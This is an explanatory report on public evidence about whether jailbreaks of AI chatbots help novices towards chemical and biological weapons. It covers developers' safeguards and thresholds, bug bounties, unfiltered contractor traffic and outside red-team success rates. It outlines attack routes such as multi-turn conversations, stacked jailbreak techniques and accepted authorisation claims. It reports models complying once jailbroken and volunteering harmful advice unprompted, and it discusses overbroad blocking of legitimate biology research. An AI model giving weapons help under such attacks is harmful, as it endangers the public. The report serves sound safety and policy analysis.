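# Whether AI jailbreaks help non-experts towards chemical and biological weapons: the public evidence

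## The question, the safeguards and the people concerned

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about biology and chemistry. Some of this information would help a person trying to make a weapon, so the companies that build the models train them to refuse requests for it and add further safeguards to the most capable ones. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have stopped, and people outside the companies keep finding new jailbreaks.

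Six things have to be true for a working jailbreak to give someone with little or no training real help towards a weapon. Most studies test only one or two of them.

1. The model knows enough. A jailbreak cannot release knowledge that the model lacks. Developers check for it before release, often on versions without the usual safeguards.
2. The jailbreak gets past the safeguards, and goes on doing so for as long as the person needs help. Outside testers who attack the models supply much of the evidence here.
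3. The answers stay good. A model may answer under a jailbreak but answer less accurately, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Benchmark experiments measure it.
4. The person can ask useful questions and notice wrong answers. Trials in which people carry out written biology tasks bear on this, as do records of real users and experts' readings of their transcripts.
5. The work succeeds in the physical world, with real materials and equipment. Laboratory trials are the most direct test.
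6. Nobody intervenes in time. Developers' records of the accounts they have shut down give a partial view, but suppliers, health authorities and police could also step in, and no test of a model captures what they would do.

If a person had an even chance of meeting each of the six conditions, the chance of meeting all of them would be one in 64, assuming the conditions were independent. They are not, and nobody knows the true odds. A more capable model improves the odds on several conditions at once, while a project that needs months of guidance also gives other people that long to notice it.

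Many of the barriers to making chemical and biological weapons lie outside the AI model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. In August 2026, the think tank RAND proposed nine protective measures, which include cutting off access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, deterring attackers and controlling information (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). A lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, can also be a barrier. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. This disagreement is one reason why it is hard to judge from a high score on a written test how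 dangerous a model is.

### Compliance and help

A model complies when it answers a request instead of refusing. It helps when the answer brings the person closer to their goal than they would have got without it. Many safety tests measure only compliance, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce an answer a human or automated judge counts as breaking the model's rules. Such an answer can still be useless because it is wrong, too vague to act on, or available in any textbook. A person may also learn something useful from answers that break no rule.

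Uplift, or help in the stricter sense, is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Its size therefore depends on who the people are and what they had to begin with.

"Novice" and "non-expert" mean a person with little or no training in the relevant science, but studies and companies draw the line in different places. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might soon provide "novice uplift". *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025) described the people concerned as having little or no scientific expertise, but OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a basic technical background in a relevant field. Depending on the definition, a novice could be a biology graduate or someone with no laboratory experience, and a result for one may not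 apply to the other.

A model's advantage over a search engine also depends on the kind of question. Someone looking up a fact wants information that is already in a document, so the model at best saves time. Refining an approach means improving or repairing an existing plan, for instance by working out why a step failed. No document contains that answer, because none describes the user's particular plan. People have traditionally taken such problems to an experienced colleague, so a model might offer help here that the internet does not. Refining an approach also demands more of the user, who has to describe the problem correctly and then judge a proposed repair with no reference to check it against.

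Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version tested with its safeguards removed tended to produce optimistic first plans and dismiss practical obstacles until a user objected, then readily revised the plans. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught errors more often, while the others carried the errors forward. Anthropic gives no count, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the finding suggests that the same answers can help a novice much less than an expert.

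### Why one jailbreak may not be enough

Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon would take months of work, and that a non-expert would probably need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or longer. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model's answers worse, would therefore be of limited use. The greater worry is a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden questions in a field, so the user doesn't need to find a new one each time. Jailbreaks vary in how universal they are and how accurate the resulting answers are, and in May 2025 Anthropic reserved the phrase "highly effective universal jailbreaks" for techniques that draw out detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions in a domain.

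Anthropic assumes that a person would need sustained help, and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short exchanges were enough. Someone might get a full plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thinks this is less likely to succeed but says it has no confident view.

Companies look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to get harmful help from a model or defeat its safeguards. Some testers are employees or contractors, and others work for bounties. As of February 2026, Anthropic offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Participants tried to get informative answers to eight harmful biological questions, and an automated check determined whether they had succeeded. A jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions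 could still earn a smaller payment.

### How the safeguards work

"Safeguards" covers everything that limits harmful help. Developers use several layers, each working from different information, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

Trained refusal is the innermost layer. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, so the model itself refuses. It normally has only the text of the conversation, so it cannot verify who is asking or why, and a user can lie about both. This layer is weak on its own. According to Anthropic, many widely known universal jailbreaks can get around the refusals of most current models that have no classifiers.

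A classifier is a separate model that reads the user's inputs or the main model's outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because it is separate, it can block an answer even when the main model does not refuse. Anthropic (2026) explains how this works in a plan from October 2024, which is on its policy page. The output classifier updates its score with each fragment of text the main model produces, so it can act before the answer is complete. It has to be fast because the user is waiting, and that limits how much analysis it can do.

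A blocking classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that contractors' chats had run without the blocking classifiers for eleven months. Nobody in those chats had to defeat that safeguard.

Account monitoring is slower but can examine more. In the 2024 plan, a small, cheap model scans conversations after the fact and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, whose analysis can be deeper because no user is waiting. Monitoring can also connect messages sent days apart that don't look alarming individually, and it can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. It doesn't cover what users do offline or ask another company's model.

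Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this layer contributes. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it had given offline monitoring lower priority because its results were not actionable enough. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas. The two statements are compatible, since a company can find misuse in other ways, such as through tips and targeted investigation.

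Trusted access loosens the other safeguards for users the developer has vetted. It is needed because biology and chemistry are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. A model that can predict a chemical reaction or guide a laboratory experiment can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and a filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many researchers. Developers therefore assess who the user is and what the work is for, instead of how a question is worded. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocked certain high-risk biology tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxed those limits for vetted users.

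Such a scheme can cover many people. In February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers. Vetting also cannot guarantee that the person using an exemption is the one who was approved. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked access keys, especially those from organisations with exemptions.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and alter the files of an open-weight model, so a user can run it without an outer classifier or an account that could be banned. A user with some technical skill can also train the model to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

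### The developers' thresholds

Three leading developers have published the level of capability at which they consider stronger safeguards necessary. The definitions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

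| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the help makes possible | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None stated |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying novel weapons without one of the few world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
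| OpenAI: High capability | "Novices", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios | No generative AI |

CB-1 and High capability most directly concern novices, and both are about weapons that already exist. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained this focus to reporters in 2025, in remarks that Nolan quotes, saying the company worried more about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about wholly new threats. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams and weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent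 PhDs from leading universities. OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that could complete the whole production cycle without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

Google instead bases its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold on expected harm, which is the damage an attack would do weighted by the chance that it happens. A small rise in the chance of a very large attack could therefore meet the threshold. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for a material risk of attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

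People today can use several capable chatbots, including open-weight ones, that were not available in 2021. A new model might therefore far exceed the tools of 2021 but add little to what people already have. This means that a trial comparing a new model with today's internet measures something different from what OpenAI's threshold describes.

None of the definitions specifies how many people must benefit, or how much. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that High capability could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" make the other definitions similarly vague. Partly for that reason, developers sometimes treat a model as having reached a threshold as a precaution. OpenAI did so with GPT-5 in 2025, while stating in the *GPT-5* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully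 help a novice cause severe biological harm. An outsider can learn from the label which safeguards apply, but only indirectly what a novice could do. The label also describes the model's underlying capability, so a model can be above the threshold even if its safeguards keep nearly everyone from using that capability.

The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but the testing behind them focuses mainly on biology. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents with pandemic potential. It reasons that chemical attacks would probably have to be repeated many times to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. OpenAI also prioritises biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the combined category, so a model's rating for chemical weapons can depend largely on its biological capabilities.

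## Developers' red-teaming before release

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much help it could give without safeguards, and how hard it would be to get that help from the released version. Capability tests measure the first using a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without its usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Safeguard tests measure the second by having people attack the protected version. A developer may still release a model with alarming capabilities if its safeguards hold, and few safeguards are needed if the model has little relevant knowledge.

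Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went on general release in June 2026, shows how red-teaming results feed into a decision. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. A very good jailbreak of Fable 5 might therefore have given users access to whatever testers found in the unprotected model.

### What the model can do without safeguards

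A system card is the document on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Anthropic bases both conclusions on expert opinion, exercises with teams and automated tests.

The experts specialised in biological and chemical defence. Some did the work for Anthropic and others came from the consultancy Deloitte. They generally had a helpful-only version of the model with web search and research tools, and they asked it about every stage of a weapons project. Anthropic reports that the biologists described the model as a force multiplier for expert research because it was fast and could draw on the literature of several fields. Two rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable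 specialist. But its laboratory plans stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and some of its errors would have been catastrophic for a project if nobody had caught them.

It is hard to tell from these sessions what a novice could do, because an expert who corrects the model along the way will end up with a better plan than a novice would. The sessions probably show close to the most that the model can contribute. Anthropic also ran a trial with five teams of non-experts, who reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

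The sessions are also short compared with the project they are meant to represent. Deloitte's staff had three days with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026.

Automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. Three are relevant to known biological weapons. The first consists of two long virology tasks that require the model to plan a complex process from start to finish. The second, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), consists of multiple-choice questions with images. The third requires the model to design DNA that would pass the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders.

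| Test | Result Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| VCT, updated version | 0.221, the human experts' average | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DNA screening | Success for all 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two models scored almost the same, and Anthropic attaches little meaning to the differences. Mythos 5 fell short on the first virology task partly because its shorter answers skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. Every Claude model in the February report had already beaten the human experts on the VCT, so Anthropic no longer uses that test as a warning sign, only to follow the trend. It also plans to drop the DNA test because, according to the Mythos 5.1 card, the automatic marking can pass designs that would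 not work and fail some that might.

### From results to a rating

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with stronger biological safeguards. The decision to apply them was close. In a controlled trial, people who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on a planning task as people who had only the internet. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company applied the safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70, with ordinary safeguards.

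Since then, any Claude model with at least the general capabilities of Opus 4 has needed the stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 was therefore presumed to be CB-1, and its tests produced no compelling evidence against that. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5 was similarly precautionary. Neither rating is a finding that novices can now make weapons. A model's CB-1 tests are also unlikely to affect its release, because the safeguards apply by default.

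It was still unclear whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. The strongest evidence that it might have came from a defensive task, which was to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a person skilled in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to produce a full research plan. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist scored higher than all three pairs with one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic reports that expert graders estimated the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

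Every pair had the model, so the exercise shows how much specialist knowledge still mattered among its users. It doesn't measure what the model added. There were also only six pairs, and the time saved is the graders' estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants in the second exercise thought they could not have done the task without the model. But the generalists had doctorates in biology and worked with an expert in language models, so they were very different from the people CB-1 describes.

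However, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It often detected scientific flaws in a request and carried the request out anyway. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work. It concluded that the model was close to the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. In the same card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially increase the team's chances of success.

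Whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on the wording, which Anthropic had changed. In February the threshold covered models able to "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By June a model had to be able to substitute for scarce human experts. As Anthropic describes it, Mythos 5 comes closer to meeting the February wording than the June wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz (2026) calls substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others. Mowshowitz also accuses Anthropic of unfairly changing some of its criteria, but says it takes the problem very seriously in other respects.

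The second half of that verdict refers to Anthropic's release of Fable 5. Until then, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. The company said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. It added classifiers that diverted most biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The capability tests thus changed the release even though the model had not formally crossed the threshold.

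### Whether the safeguards hold

Most of the published evidence on Anthropic's biology classifiers comes from a standing bug bounty that uses eight forbidden questions. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a copy of the model. Anthropic monitors their attempts and can train on them, including the successful ones, to improve the defence. It generally also runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to the classifiers.

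Bounty participants and outside red-teamers found jailbreaks between May 2025 and February 2026. By February Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks appeared to make the model's answers worse.

Over the same period, Anthropic learned of no universal jailbreak in public circulation. This was better than its forecast, which was that a highly effective one might be available on up to one day in five. However, someone who finds a jailbreak and intends to use it has good reason to keep it secret. The firms that search criminal markets for Anthropic also found none, but the company acknowledges that they might not have reached the right places.

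Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming organisations had not found one either, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial period. These results appear in the cybersecurity section of the announcement, and the section on biology and chemistry has no equivalent figures, so the 1,000 hours are at best indirect evidence about the biology and chemistry classifiers. The total is also not very large, since a hundred people would reach it in ten hours each.

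The institute's result suggests that testers' skill matters more than the hours they spend. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's August risk report, which gave the impression that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible. One of Anthropic's goals for when AI can automate much of its research is for its own red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined.

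It is less clear what result would stop a release. Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry have a strong case that its safeguards are difficult to get around reliably and for long. It sets no pass mark for this, and the institute's partial success did not delay Fable 5. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. That aim suits cyberattacks, which attackers often gain from by repeating, better than biological weapons, where a single user could be enough to cause serious harm.

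### What changed in Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September 2026 with the same ratings and the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This time Anthropic published the scale its experts used, which runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The biologists' median score for Fable 5.1 was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model no higher.

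Anthropic also had its own STEM Fellows try a design task similar to the experts'. The model contributed a good deal to their designs, but the plans were only marginally feasible because the practical parts had large gaps. The fellows found that they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers, and novices would have less of that knowledge. Anthropic doesn't state how many fellows took part.

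The model's own refusals, the innermost safeguard, may have become slightly weaker. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it more readily accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify than Claude Opus 5 did. Both results come from tests across many kinds of misuse, so they don't show that the model refuses fewer biological requests, but Fable 5.1 may depend more on its classifiers as a result.

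Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 under the same arrangement. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on Fable, the public version, and a recently expanded programme through which life-science organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

### Traffic that bypassed the classifiers

Red-teaming tests how hard it is to get past a running classifier, so its results don't cover traffic that never reaches one, such as the contractors' chats that Anthropic left unfiltered for eleven months, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people on the company's feedback platforms produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. The Next Web reports, from the company's account, that outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but that many of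 those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that CB-1 describes.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts.

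An outside tip revealed a second failure. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and for about two weeks they could use models including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

The eleven-month gap led Anthropic to think it more likely that other such gaps exist without its knowledge. It also led the company to revise its February risk report, which had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the feedback platforms. Anthropic raised the rating for that period to low. Mowshowitz says that if somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a route on which the classifiers were not working. A bounty confined to eight questions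 on a monitored copy of the model would never find such a route.

### What the tests tend to miss

Long conversations are the most obvious omission from these tests. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need sustained help, but its expert exercises last hours or days, and its biology bounty checks whether a tester can get informative answers to a fixed list of questions. Over a long session, the model tends to lose track of requirements stated earlier, which would hinder a real project, but a persistent user would have more chances to notice mistakes and ask again. Short tests can't show which effect is stronger.

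Someone could also spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic began to require that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. But 30 days of records would cover only part of a project that lasts for months. Testing one product also can't show what several developers' models would provide together.

Mowshowitz questions whether an attacker needs to use a model for long. A person might already be able to manage every step but one, and a single exchange could get them past that one. Anthropic acknowledges the uncertainty and designed its classifiers to block brief requests as well.

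New attacks appear after release, when many more people have a reason to look for them. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed soon after Fable 5 launched to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic rejected the claim. On 12 June the company suspended access to both versions of the model under a US government export-control directive. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted the directive. Access returned at the start of July, and a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases.

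The technique concerned cybersecurity, so the episode is not evidence about the biology classifiers. But a model can pass 1,000 hours of bounty testing and still need a new safeguard within weeks. The 99% figure applies only to an attack that Anthropic already knew about. With the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, which might eventually let outsiders compare findings.

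Capability tests may underestimate what a model could later do. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, although Anthropic believes this did not affect its conclusions. The company had also removed some training data from Claude Opus 4.6 to limit dangerous knowledge, and says a sophisticated attacker who stole the model's files might undo this with further training. It expects better tools and prompting to reduce some of the weaknesses that experts found in Mythos 5, including invented citations. However, Anthropic observed that performance fell quickly when the person steering the model lacked expertise, so experts' results may overstate what a novice would get.

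### Permitted questions and the cost of blocking too much

An attacker could also try to get help without a jailbreak by asking only harmless-looking questions and combining the answers offline. Anthropic considers this unlikely to provide significant help, because it designed its classifiers to limit the tactic. Preventing it completely would require refusing ordinary biology questions too.

With Fable 5, Anthropic went a good way towards blocking every use relevant to novel weapons. Four months earlier, it had warned that blocking all such uses could seriously harm society by slowing beneficial research, and that it was unclear whether any approach could make the risk very low and still be worthwhile. At the launch, it described its safeguards as overly broad and said it had accepted this in order to release the model sooner. Better classifiers would have taken more time, so the early release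 left researchers with a model that was less useful for their work.

Together, the classifiers for all subjects triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes the many people who never ask about biology. Most of a biologist's requests in their field would have gone to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps switched models automatically and notified the user. For software developers who built on the model, flagged requests were blocked unless the developers had arranged for another model to take over.

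These users lost the difference in capability between the two models, which could be large by Anthropic's own account. The company says its protein-design experts sped up parts of the drug-design process about tenfold with Mythos 5. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos models to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. At first, only a small number of researchers could expect to get the unrestricted version through trusted access.

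Anthropic narrowed the blocks within two months. In August 2026, it changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to stop them blocking harmless requests, and they intervened about 85% less often, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked, so most of the remaining burden falls on researchers whose subjects are closest to the threat, including those who study dangerous viruses to defend against them.

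## Outside tests of whether safeguards can be bypassed

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, and their bug bounties are hard to compare across companies. Outsiders can put the same questions to several companies' models and publish whatever they find. Journalists, security firms and researchers have done this repeatedly since 2025 and found working jailbreaks for many models. They nearly always recorded whether a model answered, but rarely had anyone check whether the answer would have helped.

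### Differences between models

In October 2025, reporters tried one jailbreak on several OpenAI models for NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gave clear instructions in response to 243 of 250 harmful questions (97.2%). The jailbreak worked 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model that some ChatGPT users still preferred, and 49% of the time on GPT-5 mini. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, refused in all 20 tests, but 20 tests are too few to rule out occasional successes. A jailbreak that worked one time in ten would have a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

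GPT-5's refusals also did not apply to every answer a ChatGPT user might see, because ChatGPT could switch free users to GPT-5 mini after 10 messages in five hours. A free user who wanted help with a long project would soon have reached that limit.

The reporters asked about fraud as well as weapons, so these success rates are not specific to biology. OpenAI told NBC News that asking for help with mass harm violates its usage policies, that users who do so repeatedly might lose their accounts, and that it constantly refines its models.

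NBC News used the same jailbreak to ask the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of them declined. This test covered only one jailbreak. Nine months later, a much larger test found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on newer versions of Gemini and Grok.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran that test in June and July 2026. The study, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used 360 harmful questions, split evenly between five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team tried 1,500 jailbreaks, most of which combined several known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. Testing every jailbreak on every question would have cost too much, so the team dropped the weak ones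 after small trials. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of the five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 designed by the red-teamer | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
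| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded none. FAR.AI sent the full transcripts privately to the developers whose models had failed. It argues that these developers could close the gaps with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly.

The totals are a poor guide to biology, because a jailbreak that works only on hacking questions counts as much as any other. Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks overall, but it was harder to break than the older Grok 4.3 in biology, the field that worries developers most. Ten of the red-teamer's jailbreaks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information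 in every field. This is consistent with the biology result, since an attack may get some harmful biology out of a model and still fall short of 75%.

The zeros also don't mean that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more to run but can work better against well-defended models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with most of the leading developers, Xander Davies reported a 100% success rate across frontier models, even though better safeguards had made the attacks much harder. That seems to mean that his team eventually broke every system, not that every question got an answer. The team had worked on earlier models, but its record is a reason to read FAR.AI's zeros as evidence that jailbreaking has become harder, not impossible.

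### Single questions and conversations

Most safety benchmarks send a model one message and judge one reply, but a real user can argue, rephrase and build on earlier answers. In *Proprietary Problems* (27 May 2026), Conley and Chang tested both situations for the technology company Cisco, using 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in all) and also made a total of 6,986 attacks over multi-message conversations.

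Many models were much easier to jailbreak in a conversation than with a single prompt. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's three Nova models, the rate was lower in conversation. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded about a third of the time with single prompts but only 7.89% of the time in conversation, the lowest conversation rate of any model tested. A buyer who compared only single-prompt scores could therefore choose a model that is easier to jailbreak in conversation.

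The highest rate in conversation was 88.30%, for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning on, the same model's rate was 43.47%. This one setting, which a user might never see, made a bigger difference than the gap between most of the models.

These results, which range from 8% to 88%, come from conversations about many kinds of harm, including murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Press coverage nonetheless linked them to biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* puts the top rate of 88% in its headline. Conley and Chang made only about five attacks per model in most categories, so a model's rate in those categories could change only in steps of about 20 percentage points. They warn against treating such figures as precise.

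The Next Web also relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. The Next Web's article doesn't give a success rate or a specialist's opinion of what the chatbots produced. The finding is evidence that determined testers could get past the refusals, but the information could have been anything from a textbook fact to a serious secret.

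Conley and Chang also provide little evidence about classifiers, because they tested the underlying models and did not try to measure finished products with added content filters. Much of the protection against biological misuse comes from those filters.

### Refusals of plain requests

A model can refuse every plain request and still have weak safeguards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, refused all the direct harmful requests that FAR.AI sent it in a test published in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every field, including chemical and biological weapons. The quickest took about 15 minutes of effort and was an already published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked without any changes. The team did not report in the post how many questions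 it used.

A dispute over Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, centred on the same distinction. In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard found it could get two of the models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons. The BBC reported the finding in September, and *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), from the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, summarises the BBC's story. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that once jailbroken, the model also gave recommendations on other harmful subjects without being asked.

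Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard says it heard nothing until the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September. Moonshot then began an internal review and told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests.

That reply may well be accurate, but it does not address the finding. FAR.AI found that a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under a jailbreak (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). A company that tested only direct requests would see the model refuse almost all of them.

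Direct requests sometimes work too. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* describes a test of 10 commercial models on 200 new CBRN questions and 180 from an existing benchmark. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time, and one jailbreak raised that to 86.0%. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small model from the French company Mistral.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

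The testers measured different things, so ranking all these percentages, from DeepSeek's 100% to GPT-5's zero, would mean very little.

| Test | Subject of the questions | Who or what judged the answers | Specialist check of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
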